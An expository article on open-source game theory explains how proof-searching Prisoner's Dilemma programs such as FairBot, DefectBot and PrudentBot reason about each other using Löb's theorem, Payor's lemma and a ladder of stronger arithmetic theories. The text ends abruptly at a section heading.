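# Provable cooperation between Prisoner's Dilemma bots: what FairBot, DefectBot and their relatives can prove about each other

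## Programs that read each other's code, and the logic they use

Open-source game theory studies games between computer programs that can read each other's source code before they move. Most of the work concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two self-interested players end up worse off than if both had cooperated. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that short programs can avoid this outcome in a single round, without any prior agreement between their programmers. One of them, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

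How such programs play against each other is therefore a question of mathematical logic, and the answer depends on which axioms they reason from. Ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove some outcomes, others need an additional axiom, and in a few pairings neither player's own axioms are enough to prove what happens.

### The game and its first players

Two players move once, at the same time. Each either cooperates (C) or defects (D), and a typical set of payoffs looks like this, with the first player's payoff first in each cell:

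| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each pair of moves lists the first-named player's move first, so in (D, C) that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better either way, and the same reasoning holds for the second player, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, the argument needs only the order of the four payoffs, from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Because the game is one-shot, neither player can punish a defector in a later round.

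Now suppose each player submits a program to make the move. This alone changes nothing, as the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, because submitting a program that defects is just a roundabout way of defecting. But if each program receives the other's source code as input, its move can depend on how the opponent decides.

X(Y) = C means that program X cooperates when given the source code of program Y, and X(Y) = D means that it defects. The two simplest programs ignore their input.

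```
CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

DefectBot(opponent):
    return D
```

When CooperateBot plays DefectBot, it gets 0 and DefectBot gets 5. Barasz and colleagues call a program X *unexploitable* if there is no program Y for which X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D, so CooperateBot is exploitable. DefectBot is unexploitable simply because it never cooperates. The interesting programs are the unexploitable ones that still cooperate with at least one program.

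### Cooperation between exact copies

The oldest such program is one that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent is, symbol for symbol, CliqueBot:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Several people found CliqueBot independently. McAfee gave a version in 1984 in the language of recursion theory, the mathematics of computable functions. Howard wrote one in BASIC in 1988, and Tennenholtz found it again in 2004. CliqueBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, and they cooperate back. It also makes cooperation stable. If one player submits CliqueBot, the other gets 3 by submitting CliqueBot too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Neither can gain by switching programs alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, called a *program equilibrium*.

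An extra space in one of the two texts is enough to break this arrangement. So is a harmless rewriting. In Oesterheld's example, one program tests whether the two texts are equal and cooperates if they are, while the other tests whether they differ and defects if they do. The two programs implement the same idea but defect against each other. Programmers working independently are very unlikely to write identical text, and in a population of CliqueBots from different programmers, each group of copies would defect against all the others.

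A programmer could give the program a list of acceptable opponents. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues object in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that programmers would still have to anticipate one another, and that the programs would do no reasoning of their own. Looser tests of the opponent's code can be fooled. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

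What a program should care about is what the opponent does, however its author happened to write it down.

### Why running the opponent does not work

A program can try to learn its opponent's move by running the opponent's code, with its own code as the input. If it then copies that move, it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. But when it faces another program of the same kind, it never moves, because running either one requires running the other, without end.

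Even without the loop, there would be another problem, because rules that mention the opponent's move may allow one outcome, several, or none. If both players follow the rule "do what the other does", both (C, C) and (D, D) satisfy the rules, which don't determine which of the two occurs. If one player instead follows the rule "do the opposite of what the other does", no pair of moves satisfies both rules.

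Randomness can break the loop. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes programs that usually simulate the opponent but, with some small probability, move without simulating anything, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. The programs discussed here use proof instead of simulation, because a proof can establish the result of a computation without running it.

### FairBot, and how a program refers to itself

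FairBot's rule takes one line to state: cooperate if and only if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot.

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot looks for its proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA). FairBot is unexploitable if PA is *sound*, meaning that PA proves only true sentences. If FairBot cooperates with Y, then PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot, and by soundness Y does cooperate.

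The name FairBot appears inside FairBot's own definition, just as CliqueBot has to compare its opponent with its own text. This can look circular. A text cannot contain a complete quotation of itself, since the quotation would have to contain another, and so on forever. But a text can contain instructions for building itself. Take the instruction

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

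An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it ends up with the instruction itself, quotation marks included. Programmers call this trick *quining*. Kleene's recursion theorem generalizes it. For any computation that can be carried out on a program's source code, there is a program that carries it out on its own source code. The *diagonal lemma* is the corresponding result for formulas. For any property F that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves "ψ holds if and only if the code number of ψ has property F". FairBot and CliqueBot are both applications of these results.

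When FairBot plays CooperateBot, PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates with every opponent, so FairBot finds a proof and the outcome is (C, C). The outcome is harder to determine when FairBot plays another FairBot. Each searches for a proof that the other cooperates, but the other's move depends on the same kind of search, so it is far from clear that either will find one. Settling this requires a closer look at PA.

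### What Peano Arithmetic can express about its own proofs

Peano Arithmetic is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has axioms for zero, for the successor operation (adding one), for addition and for multiplication, together with the principle of induction:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀x φ(x)

Under the induction axioms, if 0 has some property, and x+1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each formula φ, so there are infinitely many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that checking whether a given sentence is one of them is still a routine mechanical task. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check proofs too. It can also search for proofs by testing all finite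 texts in order of length.

Statements in Peano Arithmetic (PA) are about numbers, but they can represent facts about programs through a coding, due to Gödel, that assigns a number to every string of symbols. A program's source code and a record of its computation are both strings, so each has a number. The statement "X, given the source code of Y, cooperates" can then be written as a statement about numbers, which PA may be able to prove.

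Barasz and colleagues treat the players themselves as formulas. A player X is a formula with one free variable, and X(Y) is the sentence formed by substituting Y's code number for that variable. X cooperates with Y if the sentence is true and defects if it is false. This avoids a problem with FairBot. A real program that searched through all possible proofs would cooperate on finding the right one, but if no such proof existed, it would search forever and never defect. A formula is either true or false, so the player's move is always defined. LaVictoire and colleagues give an equivalent description, in which FairBot can consult an oracle that correctly answers whether a given sentence has a proof.

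Proofs are strings too, and so they also have numbers. There is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) which holds exactly when p is the number of a correct PA proof of the sentence with number x. From it comes the most important piece of notation in the subject:

□φ is the sentence "there is a number p such that Proof(p, the number of φ)".

So □φ expresses, in the language of arithmetic, that φ has a proof in PA. FairBot's rule becomes a formula that PA can reason about:

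FairBot(Y) = C ↔ □(Y(FairBot) = C)

Levine distinguishes □φ from the statement that PA proves φ, written PA ⊢ φ. "PA ⊢ φ" is a claim *about* PA, made from outside it, that a certain finite list of formulas exists. □φ is a sentence *of* PA, so it can appear as a line in a proof, and PA may prove it, refute it or do neither. If PA is sound, then PA ⊢ φ and PA ⊢ □φ hold for exactly the same sentences φ. However, PA often cannot prove the implication □φ → φ, and most of the results about FairBot depend on this.

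Three facts connect the two notions:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The first holds because checking an actual proof is a finite calculation, and PA can carry out any finite calculation. The second formalises the fact that a proof of "φ implies ψ", followed by a proof of φ, yields a proof of ψ in one more step. The third is the first fact proved inside PA, and is by far the hardest of the three to establish. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* omits the proof, which it describes as about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering.

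### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove ⊥. The sentence □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** If PA is consistent, then PA does not prove ¬□⊥.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, so G in effect expresses its own unprovability. If PA proved G, it would prove □G by the first of the three facts and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. Hence a consistent PA does not prove G. The three facts let PA carry out this reasoning itself, which gives PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA proved its own consistency, ¬□⊥, it would then prove ¬□G and therefore G, which a consistent PA cannot prove.

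The theorem gives no reason to doubt that PA is consistent. It would hardly be reassuring if PA did prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including that one. What the theorem shows is that a certain true sentence is out of PA's reach. (If PA is sound, it does not prove □⊥ either, because □⊥ is false.)

It follows that a consistent PA cannot prove of *any* sentence φ that φ is unprovable. A contradiction implies everything, so PA proves □⊥ → □φ for every φ. The contrapositive is ¬□φ → ¬□⊥, so a proof in PA that some sentence has no proof would give a proof that PA is consistent. FairBot defects exactly when a certain sentence has no proof, so a consistent PA cannot prove that FairBot defects.

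Löb's theorem generalises Gödel's. Gödel had studied a sentence that expresses its own unprovability, and in 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. The definition of Henkin's sentence does not suggest an answer. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the sentence is provable, by proving his much more general theorem.

**Löb's theorem.** For every sentence φ, if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

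By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"), then PA proves φ. So PA proves the implication only when it already proves φ, in which case the implication is trivial. This is surprising, because the implication claims only that φ is true if PA proves it. Arbital's *Löb's theorem*, an online explainer, treats this as a problem of self-trust, because people who rely on PA believe that whatever it proves is true, but PA cannot in general prove the implications that express this belief.

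Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The sentence ¬□⊥ is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if PA proves it, PA also proves ⊥ by Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem is a useful way to obtain proofs about programs that act on proofs. Such a program's code guarantees statements of the form "if A is provable, then B is true", and PA can prove those statements from the code. When A and B are the same statement, Löb's theorem implies that PA can also prove the statement itself. The theorem applies to two FairBots because both cooperate if PA proves that both cooperate. The proofs of their cooperation and of the theorem itself follow.

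### A ladder of stronger theories

Someone who accepts the axioms of PA as true should also accept that PA is consistent, since true axioms do not lead to contradictions. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but one can add the statement that PA is consistent as a new axiom. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can add that statement too. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who saw it as a principled way to extend any reasonable theory that one already accepts.

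LaVictoire and colleagues set PA+0 = PA, and let PA+(n+1) be PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. In symbols the first levels are:

| Level | New axiom | What the axiom expresses |
|---|---|---|
| PA+0 | none | |
| PA+1 | ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent |
| PA+2 | ¬□□⊥ | PA+1 is consistent |
| PA+3 | ¬□□□⊥ | PA+2 is consistent |

The number of boxes grows with each level, even though □ always refers to provability in PA. PA+1 is PA with the assumption ¬□⊥. It is inconsistent exactly when PA derives a contradiction from ¬□⊥, which is the same as PA proving □⊥. This is written □□⊥, so the consistency of PA+1 is ¬□□⊥. The same reasoning adds one box at each further level.

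Each theory in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2, ... is strictly stronger than the one before. PA+(n+1) proves the consistency of PA+n because that is one of its axioms, while PA+n cannot prove it, by Gödel's second theorem. Henk and Pakhomov (2016), in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, state this result for a broad class of starting theories. If PA is sound, then every theory in the sequence is sound too. Soundness makes PA consistent, so the axiom that PA+1 adds is true and PA+1 is sound, and the same argument applies at each later step. By contrast, adding the false axiom □⊥ to PA gives a theory that is consistent, since PA does not refute □⊥, but proves a falsehood.

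One step can be enough to prove that FairBot defects, because PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom and can therefore prove that PA does not prove certain sentences. The number of steps needed depends on the pair of programs. LaVictoire and colleagues remark that for every pair of programs they define, some level PA+n settles what both players do, but this is not true of all possible programs. The first theory beyond the finite levels in Turing's construction, PA+ω, combines all their axioms. Barasz and colleagues note that no PA+n can determine the move of a player that cooperates if and only if PA+ω is consistent.

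### Two kinds of limit

Writers on these programs may call a proof search "bounded" in two distinct senses.

A player's proof search can be limited to a fixed level of the ladder. FairBot looks for proofs in PA and ignores those that need the axiom PA+1 adds, however short they are. This limits the axioms that proofs can use but not their length, so the search is still infinite, and the player is still a formula or a program with an oracle.

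A bot can instead search only for proofs up to a certain length, called its *budget*. Levine writes FairBot_k for the version of FairBot with budget k. There are finitely many texts of length at most k, so FairBot_k checks them all and then moves. A computer could run it, at least in principle, and it always gives an answer. But it may defect where FairBot cooperates, because the shortest proof may be longer than k.

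An author can set the two limits separately; for example, a program might search PA+3 for proofs of up to a million symbols. But the limits interact, because moving to a stronger theory can shorten some proofs enormously, as Gödel showed in 1936. Let S be a sentence stating that S itself has no PA proof of fewer than a googolplex symbols (a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10^100). If S had such a proof, PA could verify that the proof exists, and so would refute S as well as prove it. So if PA is consistent, S is true. PA does prove S, by checking every shorter text and finding that none is a proof of S, but every PA proof of S has at least a googolplex symbols. In PA+1, the short argument above that S is true amounts to a proof, because it assumes only that PA is consistent. A program limited to proofs of fewer than a googolplex symbols will never find a proof of S in PA, but it could find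 one in PA+1 with comparatively modest effort.

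## FairBot against FairBot: a proof of mutual cooperation

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each player's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, so it is natural to expect both proof searches to fail and both players to defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what two FairBots with a large budget would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that they would defect.

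In fact the two FairBots cooperate, and PA proves that they do. (The same is true with a large enough budget, though the proof is more delicate.)

### Why defection looks inevitable

The most common argument that two FairBots would defect against each other is that a proof of cooperation would have to be infinitely long. FairBot must prove that its copy cooperates, but the copy cooperates only if it proves that FairBot cooperates, so FairBot seems to need a proof that there is a proof that there is a proof, without end. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry that no proof of limited length could contain such a regress.

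Programs that run each other fall into this regress, but proofs can avoid it. A proof can establish that another proof exists without containing it, and it can use a sentence that refers to itself to handle all the levels at once.

A second argument is that mutual cooperation and mutual defection look equally consistent. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, an online essay, describes mutual defection as a circle of suspicion, in which each player defects because the other might. This would be a fair description if the players copied each other's moves, but FairBot's move depends on what PA can prove. Write x for the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Copying would give x ↔ x, which holds whatever x is, while FairBot's code gives x ↔ □x, which is much more restrictive.

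Barasz and colleagues use a theorem of provability logic, the logic of the symbol □, about equations of this kind. If the unknown sentence occurs only inside boxes, PA proves that any two solutions are equivalent. One solution of x ↔ □x is the sentence 0 = 0, because PA proves 0 = 0 and therefore proves □(0 = 0). Every other solution is provably equivalent to 0 = 0 and so provable, which rules out mutual defection as a second solution, even though it looks consistent.

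The uniqueness theorem itself depends on Löb's theorem, which also gives a more direct proof of cooperation.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a paradox that Löb included in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) at his referee's suggestion. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is ..." Suppose B is true. Then the conditional it states holds and its condition is met, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, so is A, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true, even though A could be any sentence.

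If "true" is replaced by "provable", the paradox turns into a theorem. Suppose that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence ψ for which PA proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The proof also needs the three facts about provability. Fact 1 lets us put a box in front of anything PA has proved. Fact 2 turns □(α → β) into □α → □β. Fact 3 turns □α into □□α.

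| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | choice of ψ |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | line 1, fact 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | line 2, fact 2 |
| 4 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | fact 2 |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | fact 3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | lines 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ | line 8, choice of ψ |
| 10 | □ψ | line 9, fact 1 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

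Lines 1 to 6 formalise a simple argument. Anyone with a proof of ψ can verify that proof, which establishes □ψ. Since ψ states that □ψ implies φ, they can then prove φ.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, to go from □φ to φ. The corresponding step in the paradox, from "A is true" to A, is always allowed, so the paradox would prove everything. The theorem avoids this because the step from □φ to φ is allowed only when PA can prove □φ → φ.

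### From one FairBot to two

Let φ be the sentence "FairBot(FairBot) = C". FairBot cooperates whenever PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and here the opponent is FairBot, so PA can prove □φ → φ from the code. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ. FairBot's search therefore finds a proof of φ, and FairBot cooperates.

PA can prove this instance of □φ → φ because FairBot acts on the proof. If PA proves that FairBot cooperates, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, whether or not PA is reliable about anything else.

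The result is due to Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it. Barasz and colleagues credit him with introducing FairBot there in 2010, and their proof that it cooperates with itself comes from an unpublished draft of his. In *AI cooperation in practice*, he posed two puzzles. In the easier one, a program searches all proofs up to some huge length for a proof that it returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 otherwise. In the harder one, two programs each search for a proof that both return the same value. In *Loebian cooperation version 2*, he later stated the result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can cooperate whenever their decision processes are symmetric.

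The proof so far uses the fact that both players are the same program, so that one sentence describes both moves. CliqueBot could do as much. To see what FairBot adds, suppose that two programmers write FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ separately, and let

- A be the sentence "FairBot₁(FairBot₂) = C", and
- B be the sentence "FairBot₂(FairBot₁) = C".

FairBot₁ cooperates if PA proves B, and FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves A. PA can prove both of these implications from the two source codes, and the rest follows:

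| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | code of FairBot₁ |
| 2 | □A → B | code of FairBot₂ |
| 3 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each |
| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A ∧ B | line 5, Löb's theorem |

Barasz and colleagues call this a Löbian circle; here it is called a *Löb cycle*. PA needs only lines 1 and 2 from the two texts, so it doesn't matter which program is longer or whether they use the same variable names.

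Those lines are also weaker than the full definition of FairBot, because they require each bot to cooperate when it finds a proof but leave open what it does when it finds none. Any two programs for which PA can prove these implications will cooperate with each other, even if one of them also cooperates for other reasons.

### Henkin's question

If φ is the statement "FairBot(FairBot) = C", PA proves φ ↔ □φ, so φ is equivalent to the statement that φ is provable. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* points out that φ is therefore a Henkin sentence, the kind that Leon Henkin asked about in 1952, long before anyone wrote FairBot. The joint statement A ∧ B about two separately written FairBots is also a Henkin sentence.

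Henkin asked whether his sentence was provable or independent, and did not mention that it might be refutable. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, suggest that he had already excluded this. A theory that refuted the sentence would also prove it unprovable, and no consistent theory of this kind can prove any sentence unprovable. But without Löb's theorem, we could not rule out that PA leaves FairBot's move against itself undecided.

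Georg Kreisel published the first answer in 1953, which was that it depends on which formula expresses provability. He accepted any formula that the theory proves for exactly the provable sentences, which let him make the Henkin sentence either provable or refutable. Henkin suggested simpler examples, and his refutable one has a counterpart among the bots. Suppose a FairBot uses an ordinary proof search, except that the search always reports failure on the sentence stating that this bot cooperates with itself. The bot then defects against itself, so the sentence is false. If PA is sound, it has no proof of that sentence, and the search was right to report failure. The search therefore gives the correct answer for every sentence, but the outcome is still (D, D).

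The proof of cooperation fails because PA cannot prove that the modified search is correct. To establish fact 2 for this search, PA would have to prove that the excluded sentence has no ordinary proof, which would amount to proving its own consistency.

Henkin rejected examples of this kind in a 1954 review. He argued that a formula meaning "provable, and different from sentence q" does not express provability, even if it happens to be true of the same sentences. Löb then avoided the dispute by listing five conditions that any reasonable provability formula should meet, and his theorem covers every formula that meets them. The three facts are a shorter modern version of these conditions. Löb's first draft treated only Henkin's sentence, and the referee suggested stating the result for all φ.

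Anyone building a FairBot needs both a search that gives the right answers and a proof system that can prove basic facts about how the search works.

### Why cooperation wins over defection

Nothing in Löb's theorem favours cooperation. Barasz and colleagues explain the outcome by FairBot's positive criterion for action: FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof, and defects by default. Exchanging the two moves gives the mirror bot:

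```
MirrorBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(MirrorBot) = D":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Let φ now be "MirrorBot(MirrorBot) = D". If PA proves φ, MirrorBot finds the proof and defects, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ, so MirrorBot defects against itself.

Critch and colleagues study a version of this bot with a limited proof search and call it CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". They prove that it defects against itself when its search budget is large. The result differs from FairBot's because CUPOD searches for a proof of defection, while FairBot searches for a proof of cooperation. They report that many readers expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot, since it cooperates by default and (if PA is sound) never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

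If a program looks for several proofs in turn, the order can affect what it returns. Slepnev, writing as Cousin it on LessWrong's old wiki, gives an example. His program first looks for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then for 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. He argues that it returns 1. If it looked for a proof about 2 first, the same argument would show that it returns 2.

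Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could face a similar choice. Suppose two organisations cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well, but each is ready to defect once it can confidently predict that the other will. Opening their records to each other might then lead both to defect. Critch and colleagues advise such institutions to adopt FairBot's policy before they become transparent. This is an analogy, since institutions do not search for formal proofs, and the researchers only conjecture that their results can be adapted to apply to institutions more directly.

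### Different languages and different axioms

FairBots in different programming languages can cooperate, because PA can describe programs in any of them. The two may also use different schemes for coding texts as numbers. They can even search for proofs in different theories. Barasz and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, which is that there is some theory S such that

1. Löb's theorem holds for S,
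2. both players' theories prove everything that S proves, and
3. S can itself prove the second point, along with the facts about the two programs that the argument needs.

The most striking example uses two theories that contradict each other. FairBot₁ searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom □⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent. FairBot₂ searches in PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent. Here □₁ and □₂ denote provability in these two theories, and S is PA.

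The two codes give □₁B → A and □₂A → B. Every PA proof is also a proof in both of the larger theories, and PA can verify this, so PA proves □B → □₁B and □A → □₂A. Combining these gives □B → A and □A → B, which is the Löb cycle again. PA therefore proves A ∧ B without using either of the axioms on which the players disagree, and both players find that proof.

FairBot₁ cooperates with other FairBots, but its false axiom makes it exploitable. Let Y be a program that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. FairBot₁'s theory has the axiom that PA is inconsistent, so it proves that Y cooperates, and FairBot₁ cooperates with Y. But PA is consistent, so Y defects.

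### Payor's lemma

Many people who accept the proof by Löb's theorem still find it unsatisfying. According to *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, it gives no mechanism or chain of thought that a player could follow to decide to cooperate. Critch and colleagues also find it somewhat unsatisfying, because ψ is hard to relate to anything about the players. They ask whether Löb's theorem could be proved without ψ, by a proof that refers to itself directly.

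Critch has since promoted a different theorem, which he named after its discoverer, James Payor.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains the formula by taking x to mean "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy: if it verifies that it will cooperate, it will. □(□x → x) means that the group verifies that it is trustworthy. By the lemma, if PA proves that the group cooperates whenever it verifies that it is trustworthy, then PA also proves that the group cooperates.

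The proof takes six lines, which *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* sets out with the reason for each:

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | line 1, facts 1 and 2 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | line 4, fact 1 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

There is no self-referring ψ here, and no use of fact 3, the hardest of the three. (Löb's theorem would give x directly from line 4, but lines 5 and 6 make that unnecessary.)

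The lemma suggests another way to write FairBot. What *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* calls the Payorian FairBot cooperates if PA proves "if there is a proof that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". For two separately written bots of this kind, with A and B standing for their cooperation as before, the rules are

A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □(□B → A)

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* puts these rules in everyday terms. A player *betrays* another if it defects even though there is a proof that the other cooperates. A fair player cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will not betray it. Suppose there is a proof that Alice cooperates with Bob, who is fair. Then there is also a proof that Alice does not betray Bob, because betrayal includes defection, and so Bob cooperates. This shows that Bob never betrays anyone. If Alice is fair too, she can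 use this reasoning to prove that Bob won't betray her, so she cooperates. Bob can reason about Alice in the same way.

□A implies □(□B → A), which is the condition for B, so PA proves □A → B. PA therefore also proves □(□A → B), which is the condition for A, so it proves A.

### What Payor's lemma gains

One argument for this approach is its simplicity. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares the difficulty of the two proofs using the diagrams of possible worlds that logicians draw to test sentences containing □. The proof has to go two worlds deep to rule out defection for the Payorian FairBot, and four for the original. The two levels are like "I imagine you imagining me", which, according to the essay, is about as far as people go when they think through such problems.

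The other argument concerns uncertainty. Real agents rarely have proofs, and Abram Demski argues in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that Löb's theorem has no good counterpart for probabilities. For example, suppose □x means "x is at least 90% likely" and x is "it will rain". Someone who considers rain very unlikely can still be almost certain that *if* they thought rain at least 90% likely, it would rain, because they know the "if" part is false. They believe □x → x, but it would be absurd to conclude that they must also believe x.

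The proof of Löb's theorem also requires more of □ than the proof of Payor's lemma does. It uses fact 2 at line 4, while the proof of Payor's lemma needs only a weaker rule, that if PA proves a → b, then □a implies □b. The weaker rule holds for probabilities, since b is then at least as likely as a, but fact 2 fails because if a and a → b are each 90% likely, b may be only 80% likely.

The wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version as a possibility. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Demski left open whether one could consistently add the axioms he needed for a system to reason about its own probabilities. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* proposes a construction that would allow this. Even if the construction works, the lemma still wouldn't provide a decision procedure, and Demski writes that he isn't sure how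 to get one.

With ordinary provability, on the other hand, the Payorian FairBot turns out to be FairBot. Let A mean that the Payorian FairBot cooperates with some opponent, and B that the opponent cooperates with it. The rule A ↔ □(□A → B) lets PA prove three things:

1. □B → A. Since B implies □A → B, a proof of B yields a proof of □A → B, and the bot cooperates.
2. A → □A. By its rule, A is equivalent to a sentence that begins with a box, and fact 3 adds another box in front of it.
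3. A → □B. If A holds, there is a proof of □A → B. By step 2 and fact 3, there is also a proof of □A. Together they yield a proof of B.

Steps 1 and 3 give A ↔ □B, the rule that defines FairBot. This half of the equivalence does not need Löb's theorem, but the other half, that the original FairBot also satisfies Payor's rule, does. *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, a July 2026 follow-up to *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, comes to the same conclusion.

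Payor's lemma therefore adds no new player to the game. Cooperation is easier to prove from Payor's rule, but deriving that rule from FairBot's requires Löb's theorem.

### Is there only one FairBot?

Slepnev's harder puzzle contains another rule equivalent to FairBot's, which is to cooperate if there is a proof that both players make the same move. The online post *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether these equivalences are a coincidence. Perhaps every unexploitable bot that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot, provided it considers only what PA can prove about how its opponent plays against it, and not how the opponent plays against other bots.

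A reply to the post, worked out with the help of the AI model Claude, reports that this is true for rules without nested boxes. Up to provable equivalence, it finds only four unexploitable rules of that kind, where Q stands for "the opponent cooperates with me":

| Cooperate if and only if | Against itself |
|---|---|
| ⊥ (never) | defects |
| □⊥ | defects |
| □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ | defects |
| □Q (FairBot) | cooperates |

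Adding a condition to FairBot's rule can prevent cooperation even when the condition is true. The third rule adds "and PA is consistent". To cooperate with itself, a bot with this rule would need a PA proof that it cooperates, but such a proof would also show that PA is consistent, so there isn't one.

The conjecture is false if nested boxes are allowed. For a counterexample, let X cooperate if and only if □□Q, that is, if PA proves that PA proves Q. If PA is sound, X is unexploitable, because □□Q then implies □Q, which implies Q. X also cooperates with itself. Let φ be "X(X) = C". Then □φ implies □□φ by fact 3, and □□φ implies φ by the definition of X, so φ follows by Löb's theorem.

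Yet PrudentBot treats X and FairBot differently. It cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For FairBot, this proof needs only the consistency of PA, which is an axiom of PA+1. For X, it needs the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and defects against X.

The same thing happens to a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, which adds one true axiom to PA. It cooperates with ordinary FairBots, but PrudentBot defects against it. Demski had warned that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on whether a player reasons in PA or PA+1, even if everyone involved is confident that both theories are sound.

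## FairBot against DefectBot: why the defection needs a stronger theory

FairBot and DefectBot defect against each other. DefectBot always defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and FairBot defects without such a proof.

PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but it cannot prove that FairBot does. The argument above assumes that if DefectBot defects, PA has no proof that it cooperates. This holds only if PA is consistent, because an inconsistent theory would prove both.

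This gap also affects other programs that search for proofs about FairBot. PrudentBot, which exploits CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot, searches for proofs in two different theories because of it.

### What FairBot's defection amounts to

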